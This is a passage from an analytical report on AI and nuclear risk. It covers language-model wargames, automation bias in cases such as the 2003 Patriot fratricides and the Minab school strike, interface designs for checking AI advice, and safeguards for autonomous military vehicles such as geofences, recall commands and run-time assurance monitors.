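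Others would restrict language models further. Lamparth and colleagues discourage any real-world use of them for decisions like those in their game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose. One reason is that the same model may control both what a player attempts and what happens next, as in Rivera and colleagues' game. The simulation could then seem to confirm the model's mistaken beliefs about war. Matlin would use such games to look for failures in AI advisers.

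If a model's choices in a simulation are weak evidence of how it would behave in real use, they can't prove that it would be a dangerous adviser, but they also can't show planners how a real crisis would unfold. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that copied human decisions well would fail to capture how weird people are.

Peters's proposal is strongest for peacetime planning. A model could suggest 50 ways for a naval incident to turn into a nuclear crisis, and planners could discard 45 and study the rest. They wouldn't need to trust its probability estimates, and a bad suggestion would waste only a little of their time. A live crisis leaves no time to sort good ideas from bad, and the evidence so far doesn't justify asking a model to rank nuclear options.

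Peacetime use still carries some risk, because that is when planners write the strike options in the president's briefcase. A model's mistaken assumption about how a rival would respond could enter one of those plans and still be there years later, when nobody remembers its source.

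## Which designs help people judge AI advice under time pressure?

Most plans for using AI around nuclear weapons require a person to approve the software's recommendations. That person adds safety only by noticing when the software is wrong, which is hard. If the software is right 999 times in 1,000, an officer gets almost no practice at spotting errors and soon learns that checking rarely finds any. During a missile warning, the officer may have only a minute or two and may see only the software's conclusions. Contradicting the software is also personally risky, because an officer who dismisses a real attack will be blamed, while one who passes on a false warning can say that the system raised it.

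Automation bias is the mistake of accepting a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose computers identify approaching aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot also wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of their 11 hits were on friendly aircraft. That matches the 18% friendly-fire rate that led the Army's air defence commander to ask the U.S. Army Research Laboratory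 to study human performance.

Crews saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so a misidentified fighter could look like any other threat. They also had little time, because Iraqi missiles were in flight for only three to seven minutes, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). In the slides' comparison, failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. On those figures, a crew trying to save the most lives should fire even if there is only a 1% chance that the target is a missile. A decision to launch nuclear weapons is very different because a mistaken launch could kill millions.

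The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. SpaceNews reports that the panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of a way to combine Patriot radar data with data from other sensors. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Giving these crews more control would not have been enough, because they lacked both practice and a second source of information.

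### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to describe what it found. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as military. Satellite pictures had shown separate walls and a playground for years. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

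Staff fed the site into Maven, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating operations, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials said that some people at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

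Former military officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) also blame humans, who had supplied the old data. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says people kept the final authority over what to attack.

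These accounts are compatible, since the software may have worked as designed while its users assumed it was making a check that nobody was making. But the claim of over-reliance still rests on anonymous officials. The inquiry began in March and by September had been nearly complete for months. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not publish the inquiry's report before the 3 November elections. It was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the war for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

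### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI program or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

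Their reliance on the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of it had a 20% chance of changing their answer after its advice. The figure peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore be riskier than none, which is a reason to train officials before they start using a new tool. However, these percentages only measure how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right.

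In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
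| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, even after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' better practice results. They also responded to the description of the adviser's testing, while the public barely did. But in this experiment, advisers described as well tested were just as likely to be wrong as those described as untested. A label certifying that software has passed its tests could mislead careful users in the same way if the tests were poor.

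Kahn and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they read the last row as a sign that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. The row counts every trial in which the AI was right and the person did not switch, and the totals suggest that some of these people had already given the right answer.

Errors were also much more common in both experiments than they would be in a warning system, and rare errors may be harder to catch. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

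Professional experience reduces overreliance on AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

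### Too much trust, or badly placed trust?

Officials don't always favour AI over people. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, in which players advised a leader during a crisis between four fictional countries. The players trusted human sources more than AI. Some were willing to test an AI system during the crisis but not to use it. They feared that leaders would mistrust the software when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. Some noted that officials have learned how much to doubt intelligence from human sources but not how much to doubt a machine's output. Others suspected that people overrate intelligence from human sources too.

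The exercise shows what the players thought of AI, but not whether their trust matched its accuracy. The report came out in February 2023, when few officials had much experience with language models. People who express doubts in a discussion may still accept a machine's answer when they have seven seconds to decide.

Distrust of an automated system can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

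The evidence as a whole suggests that the main problem is that people's trust in AI doesn't match its accuracy. Telling officers to trust AI less could therefore make matters worse. For example, if software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, officers who trust it less could reject more of the 950 correct ones.

| Officer | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total mistakes |
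|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Rejects one recommendation in ten at random | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Rejects 80% of wrong advice and 2% of right advice | 10 | 19 | 29 |

The second officer is more sceptical than the first and makes nearly three times as many mistakes. The third does best because most of the advice they reject is bad. But some mistakes are more serious than others. If accepting one wrong recommendation could start a nuclear war, it might be worth rejecting 95 good ones to avoid five bad ones.

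### Recording a human judgement first

An officer who sees the AI's answer first may look only for evidence that supports it. To prevent this, the software can hide the AI's answer until the officer has recorded their own.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that control when people see an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one design, they had to decide before seeing the suggestion. In others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so officers may press to have such designs removed.

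A warning system could give an officer 30 seconds to mark the sensor data as an attack, not an attack, or unclear before showing the model's score. This would use a sixth of the roughly three minutes available for assessing a warning, and it might lead some officers to defend a mistaken first answer. The two aircraft experiments don't show how much this design helps, because every participant answered before receiving advice.

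### Showing the evidence and the disagreements

To make a useful first judgement, an officer needs evidence the model has not already interpreted, such as the direct sensor data that exposed the 1979 false alarm. A display could show the infrared and radar readings side by side, put any disagreement between them at the top, and give the model's conclusion less space.

The display should also show how old each piece of evidence is. At Minab, a page showing the date of the military classification next to a recent photograph and the analyst's 2019 note would have given a reviewer a reason to stop. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures for how many it misses. The function could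 also recreate the original problem if staff assume that any target it doesn't flag is sound.

Evidence can also disappear when someone turns AI output into an ordinary report. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays a CNN investigation, reports that the analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the error. A label showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted that check much sooner.

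Showing raw sensor data helps only officers who can read it, and too much can overwhelm them when they are short of time. This design depends on regular practice with the sensors, which the Patriot crews had partly lost.

### Stating uncertainty as frequencies

Many people find counts easier to reason with than percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors problems about what a positive medical test meant. They answered correctly 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of patients. The same approach would replace "97% confidence" with "in 1,000 test cases like this one, the model was wrong 30 times".

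The number still has to be right, which is hard to ensure when the test cases come from simulations. Counts of past alarms are a poor choice for a warning display because every past alarm of a nuclear attack was false, so showing the count would always encourage officers to dismiss the next one. Frequencies are safer when there are many cases with known answers, such as how often a particular radar fault produces a given signal.

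### Asking for a reason to accept

Organisations often ask people to justify overruling a machine, which makes agreeing with it easier. Requiring them to justify agreeing as well removes that advantage. The justification should name evidence from outside the model, for example "the Greenland radar shows the same track".

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told volunteers in a simulated flight task that they would have to account for their performance. Volunteers who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. This indirectly supports reviewing command center officers on whether they checked properly, rather than on speed alone.

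Officers who must write a reason for accepting each AI recommendation tend to paste in the same sentence after hundreds of routine alerts. The requirement should therefore apply only to recommendations that could raise the alert level or bring in the president. Officers should also have to give a reason for rejecting these recommendations, because otherwise they may reject good advice to avoid writing one.

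### Separate teams

Adding a second person at the same screen may do little to prevent errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation had failed to report.

Teams should judge AI advice better if they have different information. NORAD and Strategic Command both assess missile warnings, so one could see the model's output while the other worked only from sensor data until both had recorded a judgement. There seems to be no public test of this arrangement in a warning center. Using it needs more trained staff, and the teams will sometimes disagree when only minutes remain. A rule set in advance could send both judgements to the emergency conference, so that the teams don't lose time trying to agree.

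### Drills with planted errors

Officers can practise catching AI mistakes if trainers put some into exercises. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of training in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated control system with an automated assistant. Those who had experienced the assistant's failures in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but they still didn't check everything. The researchers concluded that training might not be enough to prevent misuse. West Point's results are also consistent with a benefit from training, but the academy selects its cadets, so Kahn and colleagues can't show that training made the difference.

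Drills should include cases in which the AI is right and the officer is likely to doubt it, as on the Vincennes. Otherwise they may only teach people to reject the AI's advice. Drills should also vary the threat, because years of practice against ballistic missiles did not prepare Patriot crews to recognise friendly fighters. Trainers must keep planted errors off the live warning system. Simulated data caused the 1979 false alarm, and officers who expect planted errors there might mistake a real attack for a drill.

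### When explanations make things worse

Players in the 2023 exercise said that understanding an AI system was central to trusting it. But an explanation can increase trust whether or not the answer is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and AI.

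Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that reached a similar conclusion. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The review found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently.

If an AI system tells an officer "this depends on one radar, which had a fault yesterday", the officer can check by calling the radar site. This is more useful than a fluent paragraph on why a radar track looks like a missile, which gives the officer more to agree with but nothing to test.

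### What happens to the time saved

Every one of these checks takes time, and faster analysis could provide it. It could equally lead an organisation to demand faster decisions.

The war on Iran is a discouraging example. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Commanders could have used the time saved to check targets, but the administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the Central Command team that works to prevent civilian deaths from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

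The same could happen in nuclear command. If software cut the assessment of a warning from three minutes to one, the president might get two more minutes to consult advisers. But planners might instead schedule the decision two minutes earlier. They might also cut the staff who did the work by hand, which would make it hard to slow down again. Each side in a crisis may also fear that the other's software will let it act first.

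### Reserving minutes for checking

Governments can decide in advance how to use the two minutes saved. A rule could require officers to spend them on specific checks, such as comparing raw data from both warning chains and calling a radar site directly, before the command center asks the president for a decision. A clock could show the last moment at which a decision would still make a difference, so that nobody treats the arrival of the AI's assessment as the deadline. Protective steps, such as moving the president to safety, could go ahead in the meantime. Commanders would have to be more careful about steps that a rival can see, such as starting bombers' engines.

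Critics can fairly object that delay may endanger retaliation. A two-minute wait would use at least a quarter of the time a president would have if a submarine fired from near the coast. The silo-based missiles could be destroyed or the president killed during the wait, and an enemy who knew about the rule could plan an attack around it.

However, if the software has saved two minutes, a president who waits two minutes has as much time left as they would have had without it. The reserved period should therefore shrink whenever the software saves less time than expected. A country with few submarines or command sites risks more by waiting, so it might reasonably reserve less time.

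The timer should be part of the procedure for briefing the president. It should stay outside the launch path so that a timer fault could not block an order, though an American president could still ignore the timer.

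## How can autonomous vehicles and weapons be kept from setting off a nuclear crisis?

Checks on AI advice work only when a person decides whether to act on it. An autonomous boat, submarine or aircraft may act far from its operators and out of radio contact, so engineers have to decide in advance what it is allowed to do. Such a vehicle can cause a nuclear crisis in four main ways, even if it carries no nuclear weapon.

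- It may follow a missile submarine. The submarine's owner may fear that the follower will give away its position. Su and colleagues warn that a state that doubts its forces would survive may plan to launch them on warning instead.
- It may stray near a nuclear base. In November 2025 Belgium reported drones over Kleine Brogel, an air base where American nuclear weapons are widely thought to be stored.
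- It may strike something that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, such as a radar or a command post.
- It may keep acting after it loses contact, for example by attacking after a ceasefire.

*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) gives an example of the third danger. In this scenario, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces depend on the same networks, so Moscow may conclude that NATO is trying to disarm it, and may use its nuclear weapons while it still can.

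Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think a nuclear first strike would follow. The same attacks by the United States would have been far more dangerous.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, reports a wargame about a conventional conflict in East Asia. In the game, China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous forces. Lead author Yuna Huh Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause the conflict to escalate just as fast.

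In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port after an American cyberattack and a show of force by Japan and the United States. The American side could see no point in the blockade. When it failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed cargo ship, and then shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

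RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves in the game suggest that two other causes were at least as important. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade was for, and China could attack machines without killing anyone, which made it easier to start attacking. The side that had kept humans in charge of its decisions took the most serious step, sinking the crewed submarine.

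RAND also argued that escalation is least likely when humans make the decisions and the losses are machines rather than people. Some real events support this. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. In the game, however, the side that followed this pattern gave up the initiative, and the loss of its machines still led to a battle. A single game can show that escalation can happen this way, but not how likely it is.

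### An unexplained sinking

A newer game came closer to nuclear weapons. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a two-day exercise that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, held in November 2025 to study long-range underwater drones in a crisis over Taiwan. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. Soon after, the frigate exploded and sank, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone.

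The published account does not identify who sank it. The Chinese team assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases on Taiwan. In the next turn, the team planned to warn Washington that it had deployed part of its nuclear forces. The United States had been operating some drones deniably, alongside others run by contractors and researchers, so an honest denial would have been hard to believe.

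Ambiguity about a drone's owner and purpose, which Garlauskas's report describes as an advantage, may be one while a navy is quietly moving into position. But once a ship has exploded, the other side has to guess at both, and will probably assume the worst.

### Limits on place and time

A geofence is a boundary that a vehicle's software should not let it cross. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes static fences, drawn in advance around known sites, from dynamic ones that software draws around obstacles during the mission. A static fence suits a naval base or an early-warning radar.

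Neither kind of control works well for a missile submarine. Its position is secret, so a vehicle would have to detect it to keep clear of it, and detection is what the submarine's owner fears. Engineers could close whole patrol areas to the vehicle, or make it turn away soon after detecting a submarine. A navy that wants to find its rival's submarines will do neither, so these controls can prevent unintended behaviour but not deliberate pursuit.

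A time limit is cruder than a geofence but harder to defeat, because a timer needs neither a position signal nor a radio. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of their owner losing control of them, and an autonomous weapon could disarm itself in the same way. However, the vehicle could be anywhere when the timer runs out, and a disabled drone in a rival's harbour could itself cause a crisis.

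### When the link fails

Designers have to choose what a vehicle does when it stops hearing from its operators.

| Pre-set response | Advantage | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Go home by a planned route | Takes the vehicle out of the area | A badly planned route may pass a nuclear site |
| Wait in place | Gives operators time to restore the link | May look like surveillance |
| Land, surface or shut down | Ends the mission | The rival may capture the vehicle |
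| Continue the mission | Jamming does not stop it | Operators can't tell it about a ceasefire |

Armed forces at war have reasons to choose the last option. Ukraine's security service said that some of its drones lost their signal during the 2025 attack on the bombers and continued along planned routes with the help of AI.

A better rule for vehicles near nuclear forces separates permission to move from permission to attack, so that a vehicle that loses its communications link may still steer itself home but may not use force. But an enemy with a good jammer could then keep a whole fleet from using force. A government might accept that risk beside a rival's submarine base but not in a battle elsewhere, so the rule could depend on the area.

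Underwater vehicles need a different definition of a lost link because they are normally out of contact. The drones in Garlauskas's game had to stay submerged and avoid detection, so they relied on programmed actions and delivered most of their data after the mission. For such a vehicle, the trigger would have to be a failure to surface and listen at a scheduled time.

### Recall and abort commands

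A recall command orders a vehicle to return, while an abort command stops an attack or destroys the weapon. Both need the same signatures and counters as other military orders, or an enemy could forge them. But signatures don't help if jamming blocks the command.

An autonomous vehicle's authority to attack can be set to expire, so that the vehicle stops even if a recall message cannot reach it. Suppose operators must renew this authority every 30 minutes, and they last renewed it 10 minutes before a ceasefire. Even if jamming then blocks every message, the vehicle can attack for at most 20 minutes after the ceasefire. A vehicle that stops only when it receives a recall could continue until it ran out of fuel or weapons.

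An onboard system can also start an abort. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* describes a self-contained NASA unit that compares a rocket's sensor data with the limits for its mission and ends the flight if it finds a fault that can't be corrected. The unit works without a radio link, but it responds only to faults that the sensors can detect, so it would not stop a rocket that is flying correctly towards a target its owner no longer wants to hit.

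### Confirmation before force

A rule could require a vehicle to have independent evidence before it fires, ideally from a second kind of sensor and a person. This matters because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe, an autonomous border patrol could mistake warning shots for an attack and shoot back. Laird worries that if a rival slows its operations to show restraint, a weapon programmed to exploit every opening may treat the pause as a chance to attack.

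Small underwater drones would struggle to meet such a requirement. According to Garlauskas, a mast about a metre high gives a poor view among waves of one or two metres, so it is difficult to identify a ship more than a few nautical miles away. The drone's sonar gives only a rough direction. The game did not cover how anyone would authorise individual attacks, and Garlauskas notes that current Pentagon restrictions might be hard to satisfy without a link to a person who can authorise them.

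As with missile warnings, a second sensor helps less if both depend on learned software with the same faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also points out this weakness of ordinary redundancy. Confirmation does not help when the identification is right but the choice of target is wrong. Two good sensors and an attentive officer might correctly identify a radar without revealing that it also serves the rival's nuclear forces.

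### A simple monitor over a complex controller

A learned controller may steer a vehicle very well, but nobody can prove how it will behave in every situation. Run-time assurance leaves that controller in charge until the vehicle approaches a safety limit, when a small monitor hands control to a simpler backup or changes the unsafe command. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup but not the learned controller, so they can update the controller without repeating the proof.

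*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system probably saved a student pilot's life. In May 2016 the student passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

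The monitor's main task is to distinguish safe states from those that are merely allowed. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe because the driver can no longer prevent the crash. The safe states are the allowed states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle within its limits indefinitely. The monitor has to act while the vehicle is still in one of them.

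The best-known version, called Simplex, switches between a high-performance controller and a verified backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup can be much less capable because its only job is to keep or restore safety. In October 2026, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer reported in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that a Simplex design for mobile robots stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults and shielded a controller trained by imitation.

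The F-16's ground-avoidance system is stronger evidence because it worked in a real emergency. But the ground is an easy hazard to guard against because it doesn't move, can't be concealed, and is well mapped, and no commander wants a pilot to hit it.

### One boat approaching a boundary

Suppose an uncrewed boat heads straight for an exclusion boundary around a submarine base at 20 metres per second, about 39 knots. The monitor needs 2 seconds to take over, after which the boat loses 1 metre per second of speed every second. Its measured position may be wrong by 30 metres. The monitor must act when the measured distance to the boundary falls to:

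*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay, *a* the deceleration and *e* the position error. The boat travels 40 metres during the delay and 200 metres while stopping. With another 30 metres for position error, the monitor must act 270 metres from the boundary. At 150 metres the boat would still be in permitted water, but it could no longer stop before the boundary.

| Situation | Delay | Stopping | Position error | Monitor must act at |
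|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, good satellite signal | 40 m | 200 m | 30 m | 270 m |
| 10 m/s, good satellite signal | 20 m | 50 m | 30 m | 100 m |
| 20 m/s, ten minutes after losing the signal | 40 m | 200 m | 330 m | 570 m |

In the last row, the boat estimates its position from its own speed and heading. A speed error of half a metre per second adds 300 metres of uncertainty in ten minutes, so the monitor must keep enlarging the margin or slow the boat down.

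Asking a person first would require a much larger buffer. If an operator had 20 seconds to decide, this boat would need another 400 metres. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) makes the same calculation for a drone aircraft flying at 128.6 metres per second and gets a buffer of 2,572 metres for the decision alone.

NASA's Safeguard, a geofencing system for small drones, adds an earlier warning line. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, sets the inner line at the greatest distance the drone could travel after the system cut its power, then multiplies that distance by an adjustable factor to set the warning line. A factor of 1.5 would put the boat's warning line at 405 metres, giving the main controller about 7 seconds to turn away by itself. Engineers need to measure the stopping distance as well as calculate it. In tests that NASA (2020) describes, engineers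 deliberately ended the flights of two drones to study how wind and slowing propellers affected the fall.

Stopping may not be enough at sea. If a boat halts 30 metres from the boundary, a current of 1 metre per second toward the boundary will carry it across in half a minute. The backup therefore has to turn the boat around, which may take more space than stopping.

### How the monitor can fail

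False position signals are the most serious threat. If an enemy's transmitter shifts the boat's apparent position by a kilometre, the monitor will calculate the margin correctly but from the wrong position. Jamming is less dangerous because the monitor can detect that the signal is gone and enlarge the margin.

Safeguard's designers added a second source of position data that doesn't depend on satellites. Their prototype used a network of ground transmitters, which nobody could install off a rival's coast. A naval vehicle would instead have to rely on motion sensors or compare the depth of the water with a chart. If the vehicle's position sources disagree, the monitor should use the position closest to the boundary.

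Accidental errors alone can defeat a geofence. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), a monitored reconnaissance aircraft crossed its boundary several times, possibly because it had misjudged its own position.

The map may also be wrong. Safeguard follows aviation standards for checking that boundary data are accurate, complete and unaltered, and its engineers proved mathematically that its algorithms detect crossings correctly, but the proof assumes the boundary is in the right place. Nuclear states keep some command posts and the patrol areas of their mobile missiles secret, so a rival's map will leave them out.

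A monitor can also guard against the wrong hazard. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work mainly protects the vehicle, for example from collisions, and pays less attention to limits such as restricted regions. An autonomous boat with a flawless collision monitor could still alarm a nuclear rival by following one of its missile submarines for weeks at a safe distance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use. Somebody must therefore first recognise that alarming a nuclear rival is one of the hazards.

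### What a rival can see

All these controls are inside the vehicle, where a rival can't check them. Arms control has traditionally relied on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show what a neural network will do. Even if a government let inspectors examine its software, it could install a different version after they left.

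A rival judges an autonomous vehicle by its behaviour, so a navigation fault near a submarine base looks the same as spying. Players in RAND's game changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, but in reality an opponent might not notice the change.

Visible markings and radio beacons would show who owns a vehicle, which could have helped after the frigate sank. But they would not show its purpose or stop anyone from interfering with it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea, although the Pentagon said it was clearly marked as US property. China returned it five days later. Markings are also useless on a submerged vehicle, and an enemy can copy them.

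Advance notice is more useful. A government could announce that its survey drones will work in a named area for a week, and use a hotline to report any that go missing. It would have to report the loss before the rival found the drone, since a later explanation would look like an excuse. Navies will not give such notice for secret missions, which are often the most provocative.

Signed logs could show afterwards what the vehicle detected and which commands it received, though they are more useful for an inquiry lasting weeks than in a crisis lasting hours. The owner could regularly give the rival a hash of the log so that the rival can detect later changes. But the owner's software writes the log, so it could be false from the start.

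Publicly declared rules of behaviour may offer the most benefit for the least sacrifice. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports on a wargame, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, about a future crisis in the South China Sea. Existing agreements suit uncrewed vehicles poorly because some require a constant lookout and others cover only crewed craft. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway.

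Rivals can exploit predictable behaviour. If a rival knows that a drone always turns away at a certain distance, it can use a few fishing boats to herd the drone out of an area. Near nuclear forces, however, losing access to some water for a day is usually better than a collision that nobody can explain.

### Poseidon and other nuclear-armed drones

Russia's Poseidon, formerly known as Status-6, is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead. President Putin presented it in March 2018. The Russian navy received *Belgorod*, a submarine adapted to carry it, in 2022. In October 2025, Putin said that Poseidon had run on its reactor in a test. Most of what is known about its performance comes from the Russian government, which has an interest in making the weapon sound frightening.

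Claims about Poseidon's autonomy are mostly inference. A 2018 RAND paper describes a drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and avoid anti-submarine defences by itself. The argument is that communication underwater is so difficult that the drone would need some autonomy. This is a good reason to think Poseidon steers itself, as cruise missiles do, but nothing public shows that it can choose a target or launch without an order.

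It is also unknown whether Russia could recall it. The ability to do so matters more than it does for a missile, because a 7,000-kilometre journey at that speed would take about 70 hours, long enough for two governments to end a war. Very low radio frequencies can carry a short abort code to a vehicle near the surface. However, an enemy might exploit the receiver, as with a destruct device on a missile, and rising to receive the code would make the vehicle easier to find.

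Permission that expires would suit Poseidon even less. RAND presumes that Russia would use the weapon after an American first strike had destroyed the Kremlin. Nobody might then be left to renew its orders, so a Poseidon that stopped without renewed orders would fail at its main task. One that kept going without them could destroy a city after that city's government had made peace.

North Korea announced tests of its own underwater nuclear drone, Haeil, in 2023, but outside experts doubt some of the country's claims. For both weapons, the most dependable safeguard is people's ability to refuse to release the vehicle without a valid order while they still have physical control of it before launch.

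## How can a government know that these safeguards work?

Governments have to rely on tests, mathematical proofs and outside reviewers to judge whether a warning program or a launch lock works, and each of these can miss something important. They can't rely on using the system for years and fixing what goes wrong, as people do with ordinary equipment, because one failure could be catastrophic and the situation it was built for may never arise.

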